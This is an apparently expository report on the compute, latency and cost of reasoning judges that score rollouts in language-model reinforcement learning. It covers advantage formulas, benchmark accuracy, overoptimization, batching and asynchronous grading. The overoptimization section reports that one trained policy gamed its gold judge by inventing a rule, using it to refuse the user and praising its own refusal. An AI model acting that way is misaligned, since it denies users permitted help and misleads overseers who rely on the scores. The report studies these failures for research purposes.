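# Compute and latency costs of reasoning judges in reinforcement learning

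## What is a reasoning judge, and where does it sit in the training loop?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scorer gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a task has a checkable result, as in arithmetic or programming, the scorer can be a short program that compares the result with a known solution or runs tests. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so developers usually use a second language model as the scorer. That model is a reasoning judge if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score or preference.

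In this report, the policy is the language model being trained, and a rollout is one complete response or agent run sampled from it during training.

### One training step

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a fairly standard setup. They trained open policy models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 user instructions. At each step, the policy wrote eight rollouts for every prompt in the batch, a judge scored each rollout from 0 to 9, and the training software used the scores to update the policy. The longest runs lasted 1,200 steps.

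The judge starts when a rollout ends, and its output has to arrive before the update. According to NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, its software for running reinforcement learning environments, a function called verify puts the finished rollout into a prompt with grading instructions, sends that prompt to the judge, and searches the reply for an agreed label. In NVIDIA's worked example, which trains a model not to refuse harmless requests, one label is worth 1.0, the other 0.0, and a reply with neither label counts as 0.5. Only that number enters the update, so the judge's reasoning, possibly a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), has no further effect on the policy.

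A score of 7 means little by itself, since an easy prompt may draw 8s from nearly every rollout. Many setups therefore compare each rollout with the others for the same prompt, which together form its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage: how much better the rollout scored than its group's average. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the common formula to the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it as part of a method named group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

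Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of rollout i. Suppose a judge gives four rollouts the scores 3, 6, 7 and 8. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.60, 0, +0.53 and +1.07. The update lowers the probability of every token in the first rollout and raises the probability of the tokens in the third and fourth, most strongly in the fourth. The second rollout contributes nothing to the update.

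Because the advantage is relative, one wrong score affects the whole group. Suppose the first rollout is a bad answer in an attractive style, and the judge gives it 9 instead of 3. The advantages become +1.34, −1.34, −0.45 and +0.45. The update makes the worst answer more likely, and the third rollout, which should have been pushed up slightly, is pushed down even though its own score has not changed.

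Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences in groups where the scores are close together. With scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7, the last rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the rollout that scored 8 got in the first example, even though a one-point gap may be only noise in the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu et al., 2026) left the division out of its training runs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) used a variant that subtracts the average score of only the other rollouts, so the 8 in the first example would get 8 − 5.33 = 2.67. This variant needs only the differences between scores, so a judge that compares two rollouts at a time can supply them, though the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size.

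### Three kinds of scorer

The scalar reward model is the oldest type of scorer in use. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers make one by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the response once, processing all their tokens in parallel, then outputs the score. Developers usually train the model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The standard assumption about such pairs, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that response A beats response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score for a given prompt would change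 none of the predicted preferences. It would not change the advantages either, since the group's mean would also rise by 5.

An answer-only judge keeps the token-predicting layer. It reads a prompt containing the grading instructions and the response, then outputs its verdict immediately, so it needs one reading pass and generates about one token. The verdict can be fractional. Liu, Yu and colleagues weighted each of the ten possible scores by the probability the judge assigned to it and used the average as the reward, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 gives 6.5. This helps separate rollouts that would otherwise tie.

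A reasoning judge writes an analysis of the response before giving its verdict. Each token of the analysis requires its own pass through the model, and no pass can start until the one before it has finished. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the analyses from three versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Xu and colleagues report in a conference poster that strong reasoning judges often generate more than 1,000 tokens, compared with the equivalent of about one for a scalar model. The extra tokens let the judge work through intermediate steps. It can solve the problem itself and compare the result with the response, work that a scalar model has to fit into a single pass.

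The same underlying model can often serve in more than one of these roles. The Qwen3 models that Liu, Yu and colleagues turned into judges can run with or without written reasoning, so an experimenter can compare the two modes at the same model size.

### Why developers accepted the cost

Much of the case for reasoning judges came from tests of accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, of which *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example. It tests whether reward models respond to substance or to style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so that the quality of the prose would not reveal which was correct. Each response has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and other formatting. The hard part of the benchmark contains the comparisons in which the incorrect response has the more attractive style,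 and random guessing would get 50% of these right.

In one of their examples, a scalar model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement" at 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence at 4.66. If these three responses formed a group in training, the formula above would give the correct one an advantage of about −0.65 and the long wrong one +1.41.

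Across the hard part as a whole, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar model, scored 46.6%, slightly below chance. Xu and colleagues compare this with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge. Model size does not explain the gap, because their poster also reports 74.4% for a judge with only 8 billion parameters. Across all difficulty levels, DeepSeek-R1 beat the scalar model that Xu and colleagues trained by 36 points on mathematics, 34 on code, 10 on chat, and less than one on safety. This pattern fits the idea that written reasoning helps most when the judge has to work something out. The ranking also depended on the benchmark, since a comparison in *Think Twice* (2025) shows reasoning models leading on RM-Bench but a scalar model leading on RewardBench, an older test.

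The comparison is now out of date. Weng and colleagues, in a table from May 2026, list a newer scalar model, also with 8 billion parameters, at 86.5% on the hard part. A judge built on the much larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 85.1%, or 87.1% with prepared grading criteria and small checking programs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released the scalar model with *Skywork-Reward-V2* in July 2025, before Xu and colleagues published their comparison.

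| Scorer | Kind | RM-Bench, hard part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 46.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.1% | Liu, Zeng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning judge | 74.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning judge | 78.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | judge | 85.1% | Weng and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 86.5% | Weng and colleagues |

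The main change was in the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective but trained on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million through human checking and automatic labelling. Xu and colleagues trained their scalar model on fewer than 7,000 pairs. Data cannot be the whole explanation, since the same recipe reached only 70.1% on a Qwen3 base of equal size. That result also provides the comparison in the table that is closest to like-for-like. When both models are built on Qwen3-8B, the reasoning judge leads the scalar model by about four points, whereas the 2025 comparison suggested a lead of thirty.

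Reasoning judges still lead on some material. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, Liu, Zeng and colleagues report an average of 86.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting and 80.0% for their best regular model. The gap is widest on coding, at 100% against 78.6%, but the regular model does better on knowledge questions. Scoring 86.5% on one benchmark also doesn't show that scalar models have solved the problem. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models of several kinds on how well they adapt to differing preferences, and the best got 69.97% of pairs right, although scalar models offered the best balance of accuracy and consistency there. On this evidence, accuracy on fixed answers no longer justifies the extra compute and latency of a reasoning judge, so any justification has to come from what happens during training.

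### Overoptimization and the gold judge

Unlike in a benchmark, the answers change during training. Each update moves the policy toward whatever scored highly, including whatever did so by mistake. The score can then keep rising while the answers get worse, a stage of training called overoptimization.

Detecting overoptimization requires a separate measure of quality that the training does not use. Human ratings would work, but a study needs many of them at many points in each run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model, and most later experiments build on theirs. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller scalar reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a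 policy against each small model while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. In the reinforcement learning runs the gold score then followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the rate at which the scorer's errors eat into it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for reward models of every size, so a larger scorer helped by way of a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. A penalty on divergence, the usual safeguard, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

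The amount of preference data also limits the achievable gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that this gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the divergence the developer allows. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4, and letting the policy drift further risks overoptimization.

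Studies of judges use the same design with a gold judge, a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and never supplies the training reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, both to label the data for their smaller judges and to grade the finished policies. Policies trained with their reasoning judges scored far higher than those trained with their answer-only judges. However, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a higher peak gold-judge score with a trained answer-only judge than with a trained reasoning judge of the same size.

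A gold judge is a language model, so a policy can learn to fool it. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, one policy got high gold scores by inventing a rule, citing it to refuse the user's request, and then praising its own refusal. Someone therefore has to read the outputs before rising gold scores can count as good evidence of better work.

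## What does it cost to score every rollout?

The policy generates new answers at every step, so the total number of judge calls grows throughout training. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, which required 2,048 judge calls before every update. They report that these calls dominated the running time.

### Counting operations

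A rough count of the arithmetic that a judge performs in one training step is

judge operations = P × G × k × 2Nⱼ × (r + w)

where P is the number of prompts, G the number of rollouts per prompt, k the number of judge calls per rollout, Nⱼ the number of parameters in the judge, and r and w the tokens it reads and writes in each call. The factor of 2 is a standard estimate for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token: each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

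The policy needs the same 2N operations for each token it generates. Training on that token then costs about 6N, of which 2N go to running the model forward again and 4N to working out how each parameter should change. A policy with Nₚ parameters that writes T tokens per rollout therefore needs about 8NₚT operations per rollout. Dividing one count by the other gives the judge's cost relative to the policy's:

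k × Nⱼ × (r + w) / (4 × Nₚ × T)

The numbers of prompts and rollouts cancel, so a bigger batch increases the judge's compute and the policy's compute by the same factor. The estimate leaves out the compute that grows with the square of the text's length, which is small at a few thousand tokens. It also leaves out the extra 2Nₚ per token needed if a run penalizes divergence from a frozen copy of the policy.

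Suppose a policy with 8 billion parameters writes a 2,000-token response, and a judge of the same size reads 2,500 tokens (the response plus 500 tokens of prompt and instructions) and writes 1,000. For each rollout, generating the response takes 32 trillion operations and training on it takes 96 trillion, for a total of 128 trillion. The judge adds 56 trillion (40 trillion to read and 16 trillion to write), or 44%. A scalar reward model of the same size would do the same reading but no writing, which would add 31%. By this count, the reasoning judge uses only 1.4 times as much compute as the scalar model.

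The judge's 56 trillion operations are also 1.75 times what the policy uses for generation alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues similarly remark that a reasoning judge can use at least as much compute as the policy, since it has to grade every rollout.

The 44% depends on the setup. If the policy reasons at length before answering, the judge may see only the final answer, as in NVIDIA's training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). If the policy writes 10,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are the answer, the same judge reads 1,500 tokens, writes 1,000, and adds only about 6%.

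Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the judge is one of these, N should be the number of parameters used per token, because the total would overstate the computation. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. In the worked example it would need 36 trillion operations, fewer than the dense judge with 8 billion parameters, though it would still need enough memory for all 116.8 billion. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses about 22 billion parameters per token and would need 154 trillion operations in the same example, more than the generation and training of the 8-billion-parameter policy combined.

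### Why writing is slow

Written reasoning takes much longer than you would expect from its small share of the operations. Because the judge writes its tokens one after another, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. When the judge reads a text, a single fetch can serve all the tokens in it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used NVIDIA A100 processors, which can perform about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The 80-gigabyte version can read about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory. At that precision, the 8-billion-parameter judge's parameters take up 16 gigabytes. At full speed, the judge reads 2,500 tokens in about 0.13 seconds. Writing each token takes only 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic, but fetching the parameters takes 8 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time and writing 1,000 tokens takes 8 seconds.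 For a single judgment run on its own, the reasoning judge is therefore about 60 times slower than the scalar model, though it performs only 1.4 times as many operations.

Servers recover much of this by writing many judgments at once, since one fetch of the parameters can serve all of them. But the processor must also fetch each judgment's key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. For a judge built on Qwen3-8B, the cache is about 0.44 gigabytes when the judgment is half written. With 64 judgments in progress, adding one token to each requires fetching about 44 gigabytes in total, which takes 22 milliseconds. The whole batch takes about 22 seconds to write, or 0.35 seconds of processor time per judgment. With the 0.13 seconds of reading included, the reasoning judge uses about 3.7 times as much processor time as the scalar model.

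Real servers fall short of these ideal figures, but the calculation shows that batching saves processor time while making each judgment slower to arrive. It cut the processor time per judgment from 8 seconds to about half a second, and raised the wait for each verdict from 8 seconds on an otherwise idle processor to 22. How much the longer wait slows training depends on what else the system can do in the meantime.

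### How the format multiplies the calls

So far k has been 1, meaning the judge reads each rollout once and scores it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes several formats for reasoning judges, of which this is the most efficient. Other formats raise k, and some also raise r.

A rubric, a list of grading criteria for a prompt, can multiply the calls if the judge scores each criterion separately. With seven criteria, each response needs seven calls. Even if each call wrote only 150 tokens, the judge in the worked example would process 18,550 tokens per rollout instead of 3,500, because it would read the same response seven times (unless the server can reuse the first reading). Bhattarai and colleagues used rubrics with 5 to 10 criteria and avoided the extra calls by having their judge, gpt-oss-20b, score all the criteria in one call. Scoring each criterion separately would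 have taken between 10,240 and 20,480 calls per step.

The single call may give up some accuracy. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a rubric reduces noise: if the judge's error on each criterion has variance τ² and the errors are independent, the average over M equally weighted criteria has variance τ²/M. They add that correlated errors do not average away. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is

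τ² × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

With seven criteria, this is 0.14τ² if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.57τ² if their correlation is 0.5. When a judge scores all the criteria in a single response, its earlier assessments can influence later ones, so its errors are probably more correlated than those of separate calls. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on how much more correlated the errors are, which has to be measured.

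Comparing rollouts in pairs takes even more compute. Scoring eight rollouts individually takes 8 judge calls, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders is a common precaution because judges tend to favor a response for its position. The judge also reads two responses per call, which raises the input from 2,500 tokens to 4,500 with the token counts of the worked example.

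A trainer can avoid the quadratic growth by picking one rollout at random as a reference and comparing every other rollout with it, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* calls pivot comparison. Judging each pair in both orders takes 2(n − 1) calls for n rollouts, or 14 for a group of eight. The scores depend heavily on the choice of reference. If the judge only names a winner and the reference is very poor, the other seven all win, so the comparison does not separate them.

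For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA arranged the responses to each prompt in a ring. The judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first. A group of 16 responses then needs 16 calls, while comparing all pairs would need 120. With 128 prompts per step, that is 2,048 calls instead of 15,360. Each response appears once in the first position and once in the second, so the ring also balances out position bias without extra calls.

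| Format | Calls for n rollouts | n = 8 | n = 16 | Tokens processed at n = 8, relative to single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | n | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Ring | n | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Reference rollout, both orders | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 30 | 2.8 |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 5.5 |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 56 | 240 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every call writes 1,000 tokens.

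The ring leaves fewer scores to average. In a group of 16, the judge scores each response twice, compared with fifteen times if it compared all pairs. If the judge's errors were independent, the random error in each average score would be about 2.7 times as large with the ring. The judge gives each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, so a response's result does not depend entirely on its two neighbors. But when the two scores in a comparison are equal, NVIDIA breaks the tie with a separate ranking from 1 to 6, adding 3.5 minus the ranking to the first response's score and subtracting the same amount from the second's. If two responses both score 4 and the ranking is 2, in favor of the first, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. This gap is three times as large as the gap between a 5 and a 4, and each response has only one other comparison to average it with.

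*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which NVIDIA released three months later, followed a similar recipe with a judge built on the same model, but compared all pairs of rollouts for each prompt instead of using the ring. NVIDIA gave the quality of the training signal as the reason, although it had earlier called this quadratic format prohibitively compute-intensive for large groups. Another way to save compute is to penalize the length of the judge's reasoning during its own training, as was done for the judge used to train *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). This reduces w without changing the number of calls.

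Agents act over many steps, so developers may want to judge each step as well as the final result. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge makes two calls for every action, one to record what changed on the screen and one to identify what the agent clicked. It then asks up to eight rounds of questions about individual screenshots before it reaches a verdict. A run of 50 actions therefore needs 100 short calls before the questions begin. Wan and colleagues keep this affordable by using a single model with 9 billion parameters for all the calls, which they estimate costs hundreds of times less than a large closed model.

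### Measured bills

Liu, Yu and colleagues used a setup close to the worked example, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and a judge that wrote about 1,000 tokens. They used four machines with eight A100s each for the policy and four more of these machines for the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. A GPU-hour is one processor working or waiting for one hour.

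The formula would have put the judge's share of the operations at about 30%. Slow text generation probably explains part of the difference. Idle time may explain another part, since processors reserved for the judge cost the same even when there is nothing to grade. Because of the expense, Liu, Yu and colleagues tested reasoning judges only up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for answer-only judges.

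When they switched to a pairwise judge on the same hardware, training took roughly six times as long, and they did not attempt larger experiments with it. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take a month. The slowdown is close to the factor of 5.5 in the table, as expected if the judge's machines were already limiting training speed.

They also had to train the judge. Their reasoning judges went through two or three passes over the labelled data, at about 10 hours each on eight A100s, and then 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 A100s. The total was 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used by the larger model that wrote the labels. An answer-only judge needed one or two passes over the data and no reinforcement learning, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. A developer can reuse a trained judge for several runs, but the 3,840 GPU-hours of grading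 recur with every run.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons of training with and without a judge. The researchers trained models to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. An automatic check compared the final answer with the known one, and gpt-oss-120b, running on its own processor, judged each round of searching. Its verdicts determined which rounds of a successful run received credit.

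Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it. Wang and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 33% in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5, because the run with the judge took longer and used an extra GPU. Their larger policy's accuracy on a set of hard questions was 31.38% with the judge and 29.88% without it. Both methods trained for 200 steps, so the comparison does not show what the simpler method would have achieved with another 23 GPU-hours.

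The judge's share can be much smaller when other parts of the reward take longer to compute. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas for solving mathematics problems. To score each list of ideas, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model attempted the problem 128 times, and a judge checked every attempt against the known answer. With eight lists per problem, this meant 1,024 attempts and as many judge calls. A typical training step took 413 seconds: about 300 for the attempts, 85 for judging, 18 for generating the lists and 10 for updating the policy.

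The judge took about a fifth of the step's time, and more than eight times as long as the update, even though each call only had to return a binary verdict on an extracted answer. Labiad and colleagues also used the frozen model as the judge, because a separate judge of similar quality would have needed its own processors.

### What a judge costs to rent

Developers who rent a model pay by the token, and the prices reflect that models write more slowly than they read. In a September 2026 price list, OpenAI charges five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. Thinking Machines charges about three to four times as much on its training service Tinker, according to its *Models & Pricing* page. The table applies these prices to the judge call in the worked example, in which the model reads 2,500 tokens and writes 1,000.

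| Model | Read, per million tokens | Written, per million tokens | 1,000 calls with reasoning | 1,000 answer-only calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $75.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Inkling | $1.00 | $4.05 | $6.55 | $2.50 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.25 |

At these prices, reasoning makes a call 2.3 to 3 times as expensive, which is between the ratio of 1.4 from counting operations and the 3.7 from the batching calculation. The choice of model affects the cost far more, since Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna. With 2,048 calls per step, grading 1,000 steps with reasoning would cost about $1,500 with Luna, $31,000 with Sol and $154,000 with Astra. A developer could therefore let a small judge reason at length for much less than the price of a score without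 reasoning from a large one.

Some companies also sell the whole training loop as a service called reinforcement fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay $100 for each hour of training its o4-mini model, including time spent on grading. If the grader is an OpenAI model, they also pay for its tokens at the normal rates, so a judge that reasons at length raises both charges.

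OpenAI warns that grading with a reasoning model may take ten times as long as with a non-reasoning one. Suppose training costs $100 an hour, and grading with the non-reasoning model takes 6 minutes of that hour, during which nothing else can run. With a grader ten times slower, the same training would take 114 minutes and cost $190, before any charge for tokens. OpenAI advises customers to choose the smallest grader that is good enough.

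Microsoft offers a similar service. According to its documentation, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a job pauses automatically once training and grading together have cost $5,000, but there is no further limit if the customer resumes it. That page listed GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, as graders. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) added three non-reasoning models, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, giving cost control as one of the reasons.

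OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It no longer accepts new customers. Existing customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted on its developer forum in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft's version for o4-mini remains generally available, but its version for GPT-5 is open only to invited customers.

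## How long does training wait for the judge, and can grading overlap with generation?

How long training waits for a judge depends on the order of the work as well as on its amount. Let G be the time a training step spends generating rollouts, J the time it spends grading them, and U the time for everything else, mainly the update. If each stage starts only when the one before it has finished, then

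step time = G + J + U

The judge needs only one finished rollout to start work, however. If it runs on its own processors, it can grade the early rollouts while the policy is still writing the others. This is asynchronous grading, and at best it hides the shorter stage completely behind the longer one:

step time ≈ max(G, J) + U

The judge still performs just as many operations, so overlap saves time but no compute.

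### How much time overlap saves

To see how quickly the saving approaches this limit, divide the rollouts into K equal batches, each of which takes g seconds to generate and j seconds to grade. Doing everything in turn takes K(g + j) seconds. With overlap, generating the first batch takes g seconds, grading the last one takes j, and in between the slower stage sets the pace for the other K − 1 batches:

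g + j + (K − 1) · max(g, j)

Subtracting this from K(g + j) leaves a saving of

(K − 1) · min(g, j)

Since g is G/K and j is J/K, overlap saves 1 − 1/K of the shorter stage's time. Two batches save half of it and ten save 90%, so splitting the work into many more batches gains little. If grading takes longer than generation, the judge determines the length of the step even with perfect overlap, and only a faster judge or more processors for it will help.

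Weng and colleagues timed all of these cases. Their usual setup gives 16 NVIDIA H800 GPUs each to the policy and the judge. In each step, the policy writes 512 rollouts, and the judge scores each one on every rubric criterion and once as a whole. With simple rule-based rewards, a step took 313 seconds, about half of it generation. Grading with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after generation raised this to 563 seconds, of which the judge took 247. Overlapping grading with generation reduced the step to 449 seconds, still 43% longer than with rules.

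Overlap therefore saved 112 seconds out of a possible 156, the time generation took. One plausible reason for the shortfall is that the judge can't start until the first rollouts finish. Generation and grading together took 291 seconds, as they would if the judge were idle for 44 seconds and then graded for 247.

A faster judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut the step to 337 seconds, only 8% longer than with rules. Both judges use about 3 billion parameters per token, so the faster one probably generates fewer tokens or runs more efficiently on the server. It is less accurate, scoring 78.1% on RewardBench 2 with the full reward recipe, against 85.1% for the slower judge. The 8% figure also doesn't count the judge's 16 GPUs. If no other run shared them, each step would use more than twice as many GPU-hours as a step with rules.

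Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, came closer to the limit. They trained models to act as judges, so each rollout was a critique of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded each critique by comparing its main points with those of a human-written critique. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, a step took 156 seconds when a rule checked only whether the policy preferred the right answer, 289 seconds when GPT-5 mini graded after generation, and 196 seconds when grading overlapped with generation. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the times were 655, 874 and 766 seconds.

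| Run | Generation | Grading | Sum | Longer of the two | Measured with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, slower judge | 156 s | 247 s | 403 s | 247 s | 291 s |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B policy | 95 s | 113 s | 208 s | 113 s | 115 s |
| Wang and colleagues, 32B policy | 376 s | 113 s | 489 s | 376 s | 381 s |

In both of these runs, nearly all of the shorter stage ran during the longer one. Most of the time that the method still added came from a scalar model, which Wang and colleagues also train at every step to predict the grades of critiques for which no human critique exists. This model learns from the step's grades, so it has to wait for them. It took 41 seconds per step with the smaller policy and 197 with the larger. Any stage that needs the whole batch's scores has to wait in the same way, however well grading overlaps with generation.

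### Why the last rollout still delays the update

In practice, rollouts finish at different times. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured response lengths while training a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 H800s, with 1,024 rollouts per step. Three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Toward the end of a step, everything else waits for a few long rollouts to finish.

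If rollout i finishes at time rᵢ and its grading takes sᵢ, the update cannot start before the largest value of rᵢ + sᵢ. The update must therefore wait for the last rollout to be graded, however many processors the judge has. For the 8-billion-parameter judge in the worked example, this grading takes roughly 8 seconds if the judge has kept up with the earlier rollouts, so that the server has little else to process. If a queue has built up, the last rollout may have to wait longer.

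Pairwise grading leaves more of the judging until the end of the step. In a group of eight rollouts, 7 of the 28 comparisons can't start until the last rollout finishes. If the trainer instead compares every rollout with one randomly chosen reference from the group, there is a one in eight chance that the reference finishes last and all the comparisons have to wait for it.

A judge can start grading an agent before the rollout ends. In the system that Wan and colleagues built for computer-using agents, the judge's two short calls about each action do not depend on what the agent does later. Their server runs these calls while the computer carries out the agent's next actions, when the policy's GPUs would otherwise be idle. Nearly all of the calls can finish by the time the agent stops, so training waits only for the final rounds of questions. This method does not work for a judge that must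 see the whole response before it can assess any part of it.

The time saved by overlapping grading with generation depends on how much of the training step grading takes. In the 14-billion-parameter run by Gao and colleagues, grading with a 7-billion-parameter judge took only 7% of the step, compared with 71% for generation, so hiding all of the grading would have shortened the step by 7% at most. In the run by Weng and colleagues, grading took 44% of the step when the stages ran one after another.

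Grading takes a larger share of each step when developers speed up generation. In most steps, RollPacker starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more rollouts per prompt, and keeps the first ones to finish. Prompts that take too long go into a queue, and once the queue is full they get a step of their own. On a mix of mathematics, code and judged questions, this trained the 14-billion-parameter policy 1.48 times as fast. Better scheduling of the grading then raised the figure to 1.99. Grading took only 5 to 13% of the original step, so speeding it up alone could have gained much less.

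### Two things called asynchronous

Asynchronous grading is different from asynchronous training, which does change what the policy learns. With asynchronous grading, one version of the policy writes all the rollouts in a step and the update waits for all the scores, so the update is the same as if grading had started only after generation finished. In asynchronous training, generation does not wait for the update. The policy starts writing the next step's rollouts with its old parameters, so by the time the trainer uses them they are stale, meaning that a newer version of the policy has replaced the one that wrote them.

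Gao and colleagues describe several degrees of staleness. Some systems let rollouts lag by one update. Others cut off long responses at the end of a step and continue them in the next step with the updated policy, so each of these responses comes from two versions of the policy. In the most extreme design, generation and training run independently, and a rollout may be many updates old.

Weng and colleagues measured 291 seconds for generation and grading with overlap, and 158 seconds for the rest of the step. If the update could run on other processors while the policy generated the next rollouts, the time between updates would fall from 449 seconds to about 291.

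The risk arises because training updates the current policy using rollouts that another version wrote. Training algorithms correct for this mismatch with a ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the probability was 10% when the token was written and is now 15%, the ratio is 1.5. A common safeguard, called clipping, ignores a token if its ratio has already moved too far in the direction the update would push it. The ratios in older rollouts are likely to have drifted further, so clipping removes more of their tokens from the update. A slow judge can make this worse because rollouts keep ageing while they wait for scores.

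Gao and colleagues warn that stale rollouts often reduce accuracy and stability, and that long responses suffer most because they take longest to generate. They therefore kept their own system synchronous. But they compared it only with other synchronous systems, so their experiments do not show how much accuracy or stability an asynchronous system would lose.

### Separate or shared processors

Asynchronous grading requires hardware for the judge to run on while the policy is generating. According to Gao and colleagues, developers often reserve a fixed share of the GPUs for it, such as a quarter. They measured a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge and found that, on average, it used only about 22.6% of its computing units. Usage is low because rollouts arrive a few at a time, so the judge works on small batches.

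RollPacker instead runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. An NVIDIA feature called Multi-Process Service lets the two models compute at the same time, which made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as when the models shared the GPUs without it. Sharing GPU memory is harder because the policy needs most of it for the key–value caches of its unfinished rollouts. RollPacker therefore keeps at least half of the judge's parameters in the host computer's memory and copies them to the GPU layer by layer while the GPU computes with earlier layers. Multi-Process Service does not fully isolate errors, so a fault in the judge could also crash the policy.

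For a developer with a fixed number of GPUs, a short calculation shows why reserving some for the judge can backfire. Let G, J and U be the stage times when every stage can use all the GPUs, and suppose the work divides perfectly among them. If the judge gets a fraction f of the GPUs, the step takes

max(G / (1 − f), J / f) + U / (1 − f)

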